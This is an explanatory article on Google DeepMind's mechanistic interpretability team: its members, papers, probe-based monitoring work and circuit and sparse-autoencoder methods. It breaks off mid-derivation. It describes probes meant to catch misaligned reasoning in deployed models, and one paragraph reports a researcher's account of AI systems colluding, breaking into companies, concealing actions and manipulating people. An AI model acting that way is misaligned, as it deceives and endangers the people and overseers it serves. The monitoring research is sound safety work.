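# The researchers of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and their work

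## Who has been on the team, in what roles, and who has left

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, also called the Language Model Interpretability team, is a small research group led by Neel Nanda. It studies the internal workings of large language models to make them safer. Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory and the developer of the Gemini models. Mechanistic interpretability means explaining a neural network's behaviour by studying the computations inside it, whereas most other testing examines only inputs and outputs. MATS, a research training programme in which Nanda supervises scholars, lists him as a senior research scientist. It says the team's intended uses for its work include detecting deception, understanding worrying behaviour and monitoring deployed systems for harmful behaviour.

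The team belongs to the AGI Safety and Alignment organisation, which aims to reduce existential risks from AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Rohin Shah, a safety researcher since 2017, heads the organisation, as Robert Wiblin noted when interviewing him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. A neighbouring group, Frontier Safety, writes and carries out the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which includes testing models for dangerous capabilities. Another, Gemini Safety, works on the models Google releases. Arthur Conmy, for years one of the team's most prolific members, wrote in a forum comment that there is no sharp line between Gemini Safety and AGI Safety and Alignment, since most Gemini Safety projects and several AGI Safety and Alignment projects aim at safety practices that staff can test right away.

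Google DeepMind has other interpretability teams besides Nanda's, so an interpretability paper from the company may come from one of them. Some of these teams have worked on training data attribution, which means tracing a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from.

The team's interests have moved roughly from *circuits* to *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) to *probes* and other practical tools. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular task. SAEs and probes both work on *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations; the language of a sentence could be one. A probe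 is a small classifier that takes activations as input and detects a property, such as harmful intent.

### The roster

By-lines are the best public evidence of who has been on the team. The fullest is on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a post dated 1 December 2025. Eight people signed it: Nanda, Josh Engels, Conmy, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Bilal Chughtai, Callum McDougall, János Kramár and Lewis Smith. In the post, the team announced that over the past year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems it could make measurable progress on. Tom Lieberum did not sign, but he co-wrote the technical paper for Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools the team released the same year, so a missing signature is poor evidence that someone has left.

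The table lists the eight and Lieberum. For most of them, the period starts at the date of their earliest team publication, though they may well have joined sooner. The choice of best-known work is a judgement.

| Name | Role, and previous post where known | Period on the team | Best-known work | Latest known position, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Senior research scientist and team lead; earlier at Anthropic | By 2024 to the present | *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) | Leads the team |
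| Arthur Conmy | Senior research engineer; earlier at Redwood Research, then in MATS | 2023 to mid-2026 | ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits automatically (2023) | Anthropic |
| Senthooran Rajamanoharan | Researcher | From 2024 or earlier | JumpReLU SAEs, an improved SAE design (2024) | On the team in December 2025; co-author with Nanda on a paper of June 2026 |
| Tom Lieberum | Researcher | From 2024 or earlier | Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs (2024) | Co-author of Gemma Scope 2 in 2025 |
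| János Kramár | Researcher | From 2024 or earlier | AtP*, a fast way to estimate which components matter (2024) | First author of the January 2026 paper on probes for Gemini |
| Lewis Smith | Researcher | From 2024 or earlier | *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025) | On the team in December 2025 |
| Callum McDougall | Researcher; earlier ran ARENA, a course for AI safety engineers | From early 2025 or earlier | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | On the team in December 2025 |
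| Josh Engels | Research scientist; earlier a doctoral student in Max Tegmark's group | By December 2025 to August 2026 | *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, as second author | METR |
| Bilal Chughtai | Researcher; earlier at Apollo Research | By December 2025 to July 2026 | *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), as second author | Left Google DeepMind |

Conmy's path to the team is the best documented. An older profile page lists a mathematics degree at Cambridge from 2019 to 2022 and a software internship at Meta. He then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, where he co-wrote a well-known paper that found a circuit in the small language model GPT-2. In 2023 he did independent research, interned at the start-up Conjecture and took part in MATS (then SERI MATS) before joining Google DeepMind the same year. He has no doctorate, which is consistent with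 Nanda's advice to Wiblin in another 80,000 Hours interview that it is a mistake to assume research requires a finished PhD, and that students should leave their PhDs when something better comes along. Nanda was 26 at the time and already running the team. He attributed his success mostly to luck, and to creating as many opportunities for luck as he could.

Engels and Chughtai joined later. Engels's last known job at the company, as listed by MATS, was research scientist on Shah's AGI Safety and Alignment team, working on post-training science (the study of the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour) and on stress-testing alignment. This does not appear to be an interpretability job, but it is hard to tell whether he had formally left Nanda's team by then or was still on it and working outside its usual area.

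Stefan Heimersheim has a long record in interpretability, including work at Apollo Research and the ACDC paper, which he co-wrote with Conmy. He has been at Google DeepMind since leaving the safety organisation FAR.AI in February 2026, but that is not enough evidence to count him as a member of Nanda's team. Cindy Wu's membership is equally uncertain.

Several people contributed to the earlier work but do not appear on the later rosters. Vladimir Mikulik and Matthew Rahtz co-wrote a 2023 circuit study of Chinchilla, one of DeepMind's own language models. Vikrant Varma and Nicolas Sonnerat helped build the 2024 SAEs. None of the four is among the December 2025 signatories, but, as Lieberum's case illustrates, they may have changed team, changed employer or merely worked on something else.

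Thomas McGrath has left Google DeepMind for Goodfire, an interpretability company. In 2023 he co-wrote a study of a single attention head (one of the components that move information between words) with McDougall, Conmy, Nanda and Cody Rushing. At Goodfire, he is the third author of a paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The paper is dated 10 November 2026, so he had moved by then, but he may have left Google DeepMind much earlier. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* has some bearing on his former colleagues' work, since it argues that individual neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe. Much of the field had given up on neurons as too tangled and turned to learned features of the kind that SAEs produce.

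### Team papers and MATS papers

A search for Nanda's or Conmy's name returns far more papers than the team has written. Most of the extra papers come from MATS, whose scholars are not Google employees. Typically, the scholar runs the experiments and writes the paper, while the mentor helps choose the problem and supervises. Nanda has mentored around 50 MATS alumni by the programme's count, and Wiblin reported that seven of the 50 junior researchers Nanda had mentored were working at major AI companies.

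Author order is the most useful clue. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last ones have usually supervised it. Gemma Scope lists Lieberum, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and Smith first, all of them on the team. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which steps in a model's written reasoning matter to its answer, lists Bogdan, Macar, Nanda and Conmy, in that order. MATS confirms that this paper came through its programme, as did *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), on which three scholars precede Rajamanoharan, Nanda and Conmy. The team's 2025 hiring post credits *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) to three MATS scholars under Conmy and Nanda.

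Conmy's website, which he last updated on 2 June 2026, lists about forty entries from 2024 onwards. Only about a quarter have a team member as first author, so attributing the whole list to Google DeepMind's interpretability team would overstate its output several times over and take credit from the scholars.

Some papers are exceptions that belong to neither group. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) lists Dharshan Kumaran first and Conmy second, followed by other Google DeepMind researchers from outside the team. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which won a best paper award at the machine learning conference ICML, was a security project led by Nicholas Carlini, with Conmy among many co-authors. People also change status. McDougall and Conmy shared first authorship of the 2023 attention-head paper before McDougall joined the team, in a year that Conmy split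 between MATS and Google DeepMind.

Scholars generally have to use models with public weights, and the team often uses them too, because it can publish a result on an open model when the Gemini version would reveal confidential details. The model a paper studies therefore does little to distinguish scholars' work from the team's.

The two bodies of work are still connected. In the same hiring post, the team described its closeness to the wider community, especially through MATS, as an advantage, because when it learns something about which methods work, it can get research started outside the company and influence what others work on. A MATS paper may therefore be good evidence of what Nanda and Conmy thought was worth doing at the time, even if no employee did the experiments.

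### The applied interpretability subteam

Early in 2025, Google DeepMind advertised for researchers to join a new "applied interpretability" subteam, which aimed to make methods that use a model's internals a standard tool for keeping production models safe. The subteam would start with Conmy and one other person. Conmy would run it day to day, while a new recruit would formally report to Nanda, who would stay closely involved as an adviser. Conmy, Nanda and Shah would set the direction together, with Conmy usually making the final decision.

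According to the post, the recruit would spend about half the time on new research and half on applying existing methods, would have much less autonomy than a doctoral student, and could expect some tedious engineering. The three leaders would choose projects for their value to AGI safety rather than for commercial reasons.

Conmy had already worked with Gemini Safety on using model internals to mitigate violations of Google's existing safety policies. These were fairly low-stakes problems, according to the post, but the team thought the project worthwhile because Conmy had to get access to activations inside the highly optimised code that serves Gemini to users, and later projects could reuse that work with much less effort. Shah's remarks to Wiblin help explain why this mattered so much. A company like Google has to produce one set of model weights, on one serving system, that satisfies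 perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and a change made for safety can unexpectedly upset several of the others. A probe is attractive in that setting because, according to the hiring post, it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, whereas fine-tuning the model to do the same classification may not.

Most of the proposed projects concerned monitoring. The subteam expected to build probes for Frontier Safety that would detect people using a deployed model for cyberattacks, as one layer of defence among several. It also wanted to test whether probes could catch misaligned reasoning with less compute than a system that checks the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It would consider what to do if future models reasoned entirely in activations, with no text to check. Other possible topics were unfaithful chains of thought (which misrepresent how the model reached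 its answer), training data attribution, and "model diffing", which compares a model before and after further training to find what changed.

Google DeepMind required the subteam to try simple techniques such as probes before elaborate ones such as SAEs, and to compare each with ordinary alternatives. If a method based on the model's internals could not beat a basic one like rewording the system prompt, the researchers should report the failure and find another problem. The post also addresses the objection that probing is not really interpretability, because a probe detects a property without explaining the model's workings in terms a person can understand. The team replied that it did not want to be limited by a definition and would use anything that exploited weights and activations. This is a fair answer about usefulness, but it gives up the claim that the work must lead to understanding.

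According to the post, the subteam began as a departure from the group's usual approach. MATS dates Nanda's growing pessimism about ambitious mechanistic interpretability to mid-2024, and by December 2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had made a philosophy very like the subteam's the policy of the whole team. After that, the boundary between the subteam and the rest of the team matters less. The January 2026 paper on probes for Gemini, the sort of project the subteam existed to do, has Kramár as first author and Conmy as last, with Engels, Chughtai, Shah and Nanda among those in between.

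### Departures in 2026

Three of those authors left Google DeepMind over about two months in the summer of 2026. All three were also among the eight people who signed the December 2025 post.

Conmy was the first to leave. On 24 June he announced that he was joining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to work on aligning models during training. The source for this is a news aggregator, and his profiles at MATS and on his older page, which predate the move, still place him at Google DeepMind. The report is easy to believe because he was already doing similar work. Three weeks earlier he had described his job as post-training to better align Gemini, and had referred to his "early influential work" on mechanistic interpretability in the past tense.

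Chughtai left in July, according to the Russian news site Life.ru, the only source for the month. The headline of its article, *Эксперт по безопасности ИИ ушёл из Google DeepMind из-за страха за человечество* (2026), says that an AI safety expert quit out of fear for humanity, but the summary says only that he left in July and spoke publicly about his worries in September. His worries and his departure are probably connected, though the two-month gap leaves room for other reasons. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, an article for India's Free Press Journal, also reported the resignation, along with Chughtai's warning that AI progress may be outrunning alignment research.

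Engels gave the fullest explanation for leaving. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), reported on 13 September that he had left three weeks earlier, which puts his departure in late August. He turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and joined METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He wrote on X that he had liked working at Google DeepMind but thought the risks from advanced AI had become too high. The Hindustan Times, in *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026), reported his view that AI could do such harm within five years.

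His main concern, according to IT之家, was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. He wrote that every AI company is trying to build superintelligence, and that the result is dangerous if alignment techniques fall behind capabilities during this process. He pointed to recent incidents in which AI systems had colluded with one another, broken into companies, concealed what they were doing and manipulated people. The pattern troubled him more than any single incident, because it suggested to him that systems with growing autonomy are not reliable. At METR he planned to study the causes of misalignment, and to assess whether existing safeguards are adequate and whether the industry can solve the problem. He wanted AI to develop no faster than people can understand and control it.

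Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a similar warning a few days earlier. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published an essay calling for slower development and for independent evaluators to have access to the most advanced systems. Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to its models, at the same level as its own staff.

Shah, Engels's former head of department, is known for a calmer view. He told Wiblin that he knows of no especially compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, though most people in AI safety expect this unless there is a massive effort to prevent it. The two positions are compatible, at least in principle, because Shah's claim is about what is likely to happen without special effort, while Engels's is that nobody yet knows how to make AI safe enough for recursive self-improvement.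 Someone could accept both claims and still disagree with either man about whether a safety researcher does more good inside Google DeepMind or outside it.

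## Tracing circuits, 2022 to early 2024

Between late 2022 and early 2024, the team's members, and people who would soon join it, worked mainly on circuits. They wanted to find the parts of a model that carry out a task and work out what each part does. They got much faster at finding the parts but had more trouble explaining them.

The models they studied are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each of its layers contains *attention heads*, which move information from one token's position to another, and an *MLP*, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities.

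### Activation patching and the indirect object

Conmy was still at Redwood Research when he co-wrote the most influential circuit paper of the period, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022). The researchers studied how GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. For example, the right way to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is with "Mary", the indirect object. They measured success by the *logit difference*, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the model scored the right name higher in 99.3% of them.

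Activation patching measures how much one component, such as an attention head, contributes to this result:

1. Run the model on the sentence about Mary and John, and note the logit difference.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence with the same structure but unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", and save each head's output.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved one. Let the later layers compute as usual, and note the new logit difference.

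If the logit difference falls sharply, the head was carrying information about which name was which. Deleting the head's output would be simpler, but later layers may rely on its usual level, so deletion can disrupt processing unrelated to the names. Wang and colleagues mostly used a refinement called *path patching*, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. This let them separate a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads.

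Working backwards from the output, they found a circuit of 26 heads that finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Four others use this signal to steer the *name mover* heads away from "John", and the name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two *negative name mover* heads complicated the explanation by consistently lowering the score of the right answer. And when the researchers knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Methods that judge a component by removing it can therefore underestimate its importance.

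The researchers tested the explanation by replacing every head outside the circuit with its average activation, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads for which the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original effect. So the circuit leaves out something important, and the paper also leaves the MLPs largely unexplained. The explanation did lead to a correct prediction, that repeating "Mary" as well would confuse the model if it relied on spotting the repeated name. In such passages the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

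Researchers still use the task as a test bed, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), but its circuit is now so well known that an AI system that appears to discover it may just be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main heads and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

### Automating the search: ACDC and Tracr

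All this took a great deal of manual patching. By April 2023 Conmy, then an independent researcher, and his co-authors had automated much of it with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that circuit researchers kept following. They chose a behaviour and a way to measure it, divided the model into parts, then patched one part after another, which is the step ACDC automates.

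1. Represent the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and an edge from one node to another means that the first one's output feeds directly into the second. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail.
2. Start at the output and work back towards the input, one node at a time.
3. For each edge that enters the node, try cutting it. This means feeding the node the value that the edge would have carried on a corrupted sentence.
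4. Measure how far the trimmed model's predictions now are from the full model's. If the cut makes little difference, make it permanent. Otherwise, restore the edge.

"Little difference" has an exact meaning. Let $G$ be the full model, $H$ the graph as trimmed so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the same graph without the edge. ACDC removes the edge if

$$D_{KL}(G \| H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \| H) < \tau$$

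Here $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

The best-known test of ACDC used sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. Other researchers had worked out a circuit for this "greater-than" task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and ACDC recovered all five types of component. But the manual circuit, as Conmy and colleagues encoded it, has 262 edges, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them. The successful run also depended on a good choice of settings. It used the task's own measure of performance instead of KL divergence, and over a range of thresholds that measure scored only 0.46 for agreement with the manual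 circuit, against 0.85 for KL divergence, where 1 is perfect.

On the indirect object task, an eight-minute run of ACDC found nine heads, all of them among the 26 in the manual circuit. It missed the negative name movers, and lowering the threshold far enough to catch them brought in many heads that the manual analysis had not found. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, therefore overstates the result when it credits ACDC with rediscovering "complete circuits" for both tasks. ACDC also misses redundant components. If either of two components is enough to produce an effect, ACDC removes the first one it tries, because the other still produces the effect, and then reports only the one that remains.

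The manual circuits used in these tests might themselves be wrong. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer, so that researchers know the right explanation in advance. One example program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Kramár, already at Google DeepMind, designed and developed the compiler with three others and derived some of the paper's theoretical results. ACDC recovered two Tracr circuits perfectly when it overwrote activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from corrupted inputs, the method that had worked better on most of the language tasks. Lindner and colleagues regard passing such a test as a minimum requirement, because compiled models are much tidier than trained ones.

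### Patching billions of components at once

Even an automatic search is slow if every patch needs its own run of the model. In Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations that could each be patched (counting each neuron once per token). *Attribution patching*, or AtP, which Nanda had described in 2022, estimates the effect of each patch, all at once. In *AtP\** (2024), Kramár, Lieberum, Shah and Nanda tested this method and introduced an improved version, also called AtP\*. All four were at Google DeepMind. Kramár led the research, Lieberum was the other main contributor, and Shah and Nanda advised.

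The method relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output would change if each activation changed slightly. One backward pass through the model, the same calculation that developers use in training, yields the gradient for every activation. To estimate the effect of a patch, multiply this rate by the size of the change:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

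Here $a$ is the activation and $\mathcal{L}$ is the measure of the model's behaviour. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many components there are. Researchers can then check the highest-ranked components by actually patching them. This exposes false alarms with little computation, but it doesn't find important components that the estimate ranked near the bottom. Kramár and colleagues therefore concentrated on these misses and found two main causes.

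One cause is *saturation*. When a head already gives almost all its attention to one token, a tiny change to its inputs barely shifts that attention, so the gradient is close to zero and AtP predicts no effect. But a real patch makes a large change and may redirect the head's attention completely. AtP\* therefore calculates the new attention pattern exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps that follow. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

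The other cause is *cancellation*. A component may raise the right answer's score directly but lower it through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% shrinks the estimate to 0.1. A fix called GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, makes a new estimate each time and averages the sizes of these estimates. This makes opposing effects less likely to cancel out, but it requires a backward pass for every layer.

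In tests on Pythia models (a family of open models) with up to 12 billion parameters, plain AtP beat every other shortcut and AtP\* usually did better still. Most of the improvement for attention heads came from the saturation repair. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, and they recommended plain AtP for neurons in that case. They also proposed patching random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on any effect the method had missed.

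Conmy and two co-authors had already used gradients to find circuits too. In October 2023 they applied attribution patching to edges and found it very effective. However, a faster search only identifies which components to examine. AtP\* uses neurons and heads as its units, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledged growing evidence that single neurons often do not correspond to anything meaningful.

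### What the parts do: Chinchilla and copy suppression

In July 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, published *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, which examined the parts of Chinchilla, a large model, to study how it answers multiple-choice questions. Lieberum led the work, and Kramár rebuilt the software to handle a model of this size.

They studied how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to the matching letter, leaving aside how it knows the answer. Smaller versions of the model cannot do this. On a standard test with four options, the versions with one and seven billion parameters chose the correct letter about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing, while the version with 70 billion did so 68% of the time.

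Existing methods worked well for finding the components. Out of more than 5,000 heads and 80 MLPs, 45 components accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the right letter, and patching all 45 recovered most of the model's performance. Some of them were *correct letter* heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. To choose where to attend, each of these heads compares a *query* from the end of the prompt with a *key* at each letter. The researchers could compress both to three dimensions without harming performance, which suggested that the heads were using a simple feature, perhaps "the Nth item in a list".

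Lieberum and colleagues then tested this explanation by changing the task. It held when they changed the punctuation and when they removed the introductory sentence. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, however, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, their measure of performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently combine general information about position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D. The researchers called their results mixed, which seems right, because the search scaled up to a large model but the explanation failed on fairly small changes to the task.

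In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) got further with a much smaller target. They set out to explain one attention head in GPT-2 Small over the full range of text the model was trained on. The head, number 7 in layer 10, was one of the two negative name movers from the indirect object paper. McDougall and Conmy were listed as independent and did the work in MATS, with Nanda supervising from Google DeepMind.

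McDougall and colleagues found that the head that lowers the right answer's score mostly suppresses unwarranted repetition. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about Mary and John, the same mechanism lowers the score of the correct name.

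To measure how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explained, they removed everything else the head does and compared the damage with that of removing its direct effect altogether. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. It also partly explained why the model compensates when the name movers are knocked out. Without the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they stop pulling the right answer down. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of this self-repair on the indirect object task, and other heads compensated by a different mechanism.

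This result is much broader than an explanation that holds for one type of sentence. But it covers only one of the 144 heads in a small model, and the paper does not specify exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

### ARENA

McDougall has also had a large influence through teaching. Before joining Google DeepMind, he ran ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, and wrote much of its course material. ARENA teaches practical AI safety research skills to people who can already program. In its interpretability course, students build a transformer from scratch, look for known types of attention head, and reproduce the indirect object circuit with activation and path patching. Later exercises cover SAEs. The material is free online, and ARENA was still running in-person courses in London in 2025.

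### Why Fact Finding failed

In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts published in December 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan, Kramár and Shah of the Google DeepMind team tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays.

The team found a circuit in which early attention heads combine the parts of an athlete's name, a few MLP layers look up the sport, and later heads carry it to the end of the prompt. They narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers, which identified the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. They still had to explain how the neurons in those layers turn a name into a sport.

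They mostly failed. The experiments ruled out the simplest idea, that individual neurons recognise particular names (for instance, by responding only when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together), as a full explanation. Each fact seemed to be spread over many neurons, with each neuron contributing to many unrelated facts, an arrangement called *superposition*.

A coarser analysis was more successful. In *Summing Up The Facts*, written before Chughtai joined Google DeepMind, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found that several independent mechanisms contribute to the answer, and that the model produces the correct one because their contributions add up. They identified which mechanisms supply the fact, but not how neurons store it.

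The Fact Finding team came to suspect that the task was part of the trouble. Comparing two years follows a rule, so a circuit for it can have intermediate steps that a person would recognise. But a model has to memorise each athlete's sport, because no rule connects the name to the sport, and there may be no explanation of the lookup much shorter than the full list of athletes and sports. The team suggested that researchers could often treat the lookup as a black box and study the representations it produces, which is closer to what the team later did with SAEs.

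## Sparse autoencoders, 2024 and 2025

Like the Fact Finding team, other researchers had struggled to interpret individual neurons. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls how unpromising neurons looked in 2023. When Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model for interpretability, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. In a project he had started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by the most generous measure used.

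The usual explanation was superposition, the sharing of neurons that the Fact Finding team had encountered. A model with $n$ dimensions can represent far more than $n$ features if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap. Overlapping directions interfere, but only a few features are active on any one input, so the interference stays small. An SAE is meant to recover these directions without anyone specifying in advance what the features represent.

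In early 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked mainly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In its first progress update, the team gave its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

### How an SAE works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a list of $n$ activations, $\mathbf{x}$, into a much longer list of feature strengths, $\mathbf{f}$. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

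$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The $W$ terms are tables of learned weights and the $\mathbf{b}$ terms are learned constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature with a negative value counts as inactive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature and has length 1. Training minimises

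$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the *L1 penalty*, is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, the SAE could use hundreds of features at once, too many for a person to interpret.

Suppose a model has only two activations, with values (3, 4), and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder multiplies the activations by these directions, which gives 3, 4 and 5, and then adds the constants −5, −5 and 0. ReLU turns the results, −2, −1 and 5, into strengths of 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the activations exactly. The first two features could have produced the same reconstruction with strengths of 3 and 4. But if $\lambda$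 is 1, the penalty would be 7 instead of 5, so training pushes the SAE towards the solution that uses one feature.

The L1 penalty has a side effect called *shrinkage*. If the third feature's direction is fixed and only its strength $f$ varies, the loss is $(5 - f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 4.5$, not at the correct value of 5. Lowering $f$ from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the reconstruction error but takes 0.5 off the penalty. In this simple case the SAE understates every active feature by $\lambda/2$, which distorts weak features most, since a true strength of 1 comes out as 0.5. A penalty on the *number* of active features, known as *L0*, would avoid shrinkage, but that number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training.

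### Gated and JumpReLU SAEs

The encoder's output carries two pieces of information, namely which features are active and how strongly. The first needs a penalty to keep the list short, but the same penalty distorts the second. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore split the encoder in two. Leaving out a constant that the SAE first subtracts from $\mathbf{x}$, the Gated SAE computes

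$$\mathbf{f} = \mathbb{1}[W_{\text{gate}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}} > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{mag}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}})$$

For each feature, the first factor is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, the second is the feature's strength, and $\odot$ multiplies them. The penalty applies only to the gate. Both halves use the same directions, apart from a rescaling, so the design needs only two extra numbers per feature.

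A gate that can only be 0 or 1 also has no useful gradient. The researchers worked around this by penalising the positive numbers that go into the gate and adding a third term to the loss that requires those numbers to give a good reconstruction on their own. This increases the compute needed for a training step by up to half, so they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more features to make the comparison fair.

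The Gated SAEs still did better. On one layer of Gemma 7B, an open Google model, an ordinary SAE used 46.4 features per token on average, while a Gated SAE of similar accuracy used 15.6. (Across many layers and models, Gated SAEs typically needed about half as many features for similar accuracy.) The researchers measured accuracy by running the model on the reconstructions in place of its real activations. On a scale where 0% is the damage from replacing the activations with zeros and 100% is no damage, the ordinary SAE scored 97.95% and the Gated one 97.7%. The ordinary SAE's reconstructions were about 13% too small, while the Gated SAE's were almost exactly the right size.

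Scores near 98% overstate how good both SAEs are, because the baseline for comparison is replacing a whole layer with zeros, which severely damages the model's predictions. The model's prediction loss rose from 2.54 to 2.89 with the ordinary SAE and to 2.94 with the Gated one, so even a good SAE loses information that the model uses.

Correcting shrinkage accounted for only a small part of the improvement. When the researchers froze the directions of an ordinary SAE for a one-layer model and corrected only the strengths, most of the gap with Gated SAEs remained, which suggests that Gated SAEs mainly learn better directions. Human raters, who did not know which kind of SAE each feature came from, found features from the two kinds about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan developed the design after discussing shrinkage with Smith, and he and Conmy ran the main experiments. Kramár designed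 and analysed the rating study, and Lieberum implemented it.

Three months later, in *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) achieved the same separation with a simpler design. A JumpReLU SAE uses a single encoder again but gives each feature its own threshold, $\theta$. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero.

Suppose the encoder's value for a feature is 5 when the feature is present, but interference sometimes produces a value of 1 when it is absent. ReLU keeps the false 1. Subtracting 1 from every value removes it, but also turns the correct 5 into a 4. JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 changes the 1 to 0 and leaves the 5 unchanged.

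The new design also penalises L0 directly. For any single input, a tiny change in the threshold usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over many inputs, however, the loss does change smoothly, because a few values always lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out the gradient of this average:

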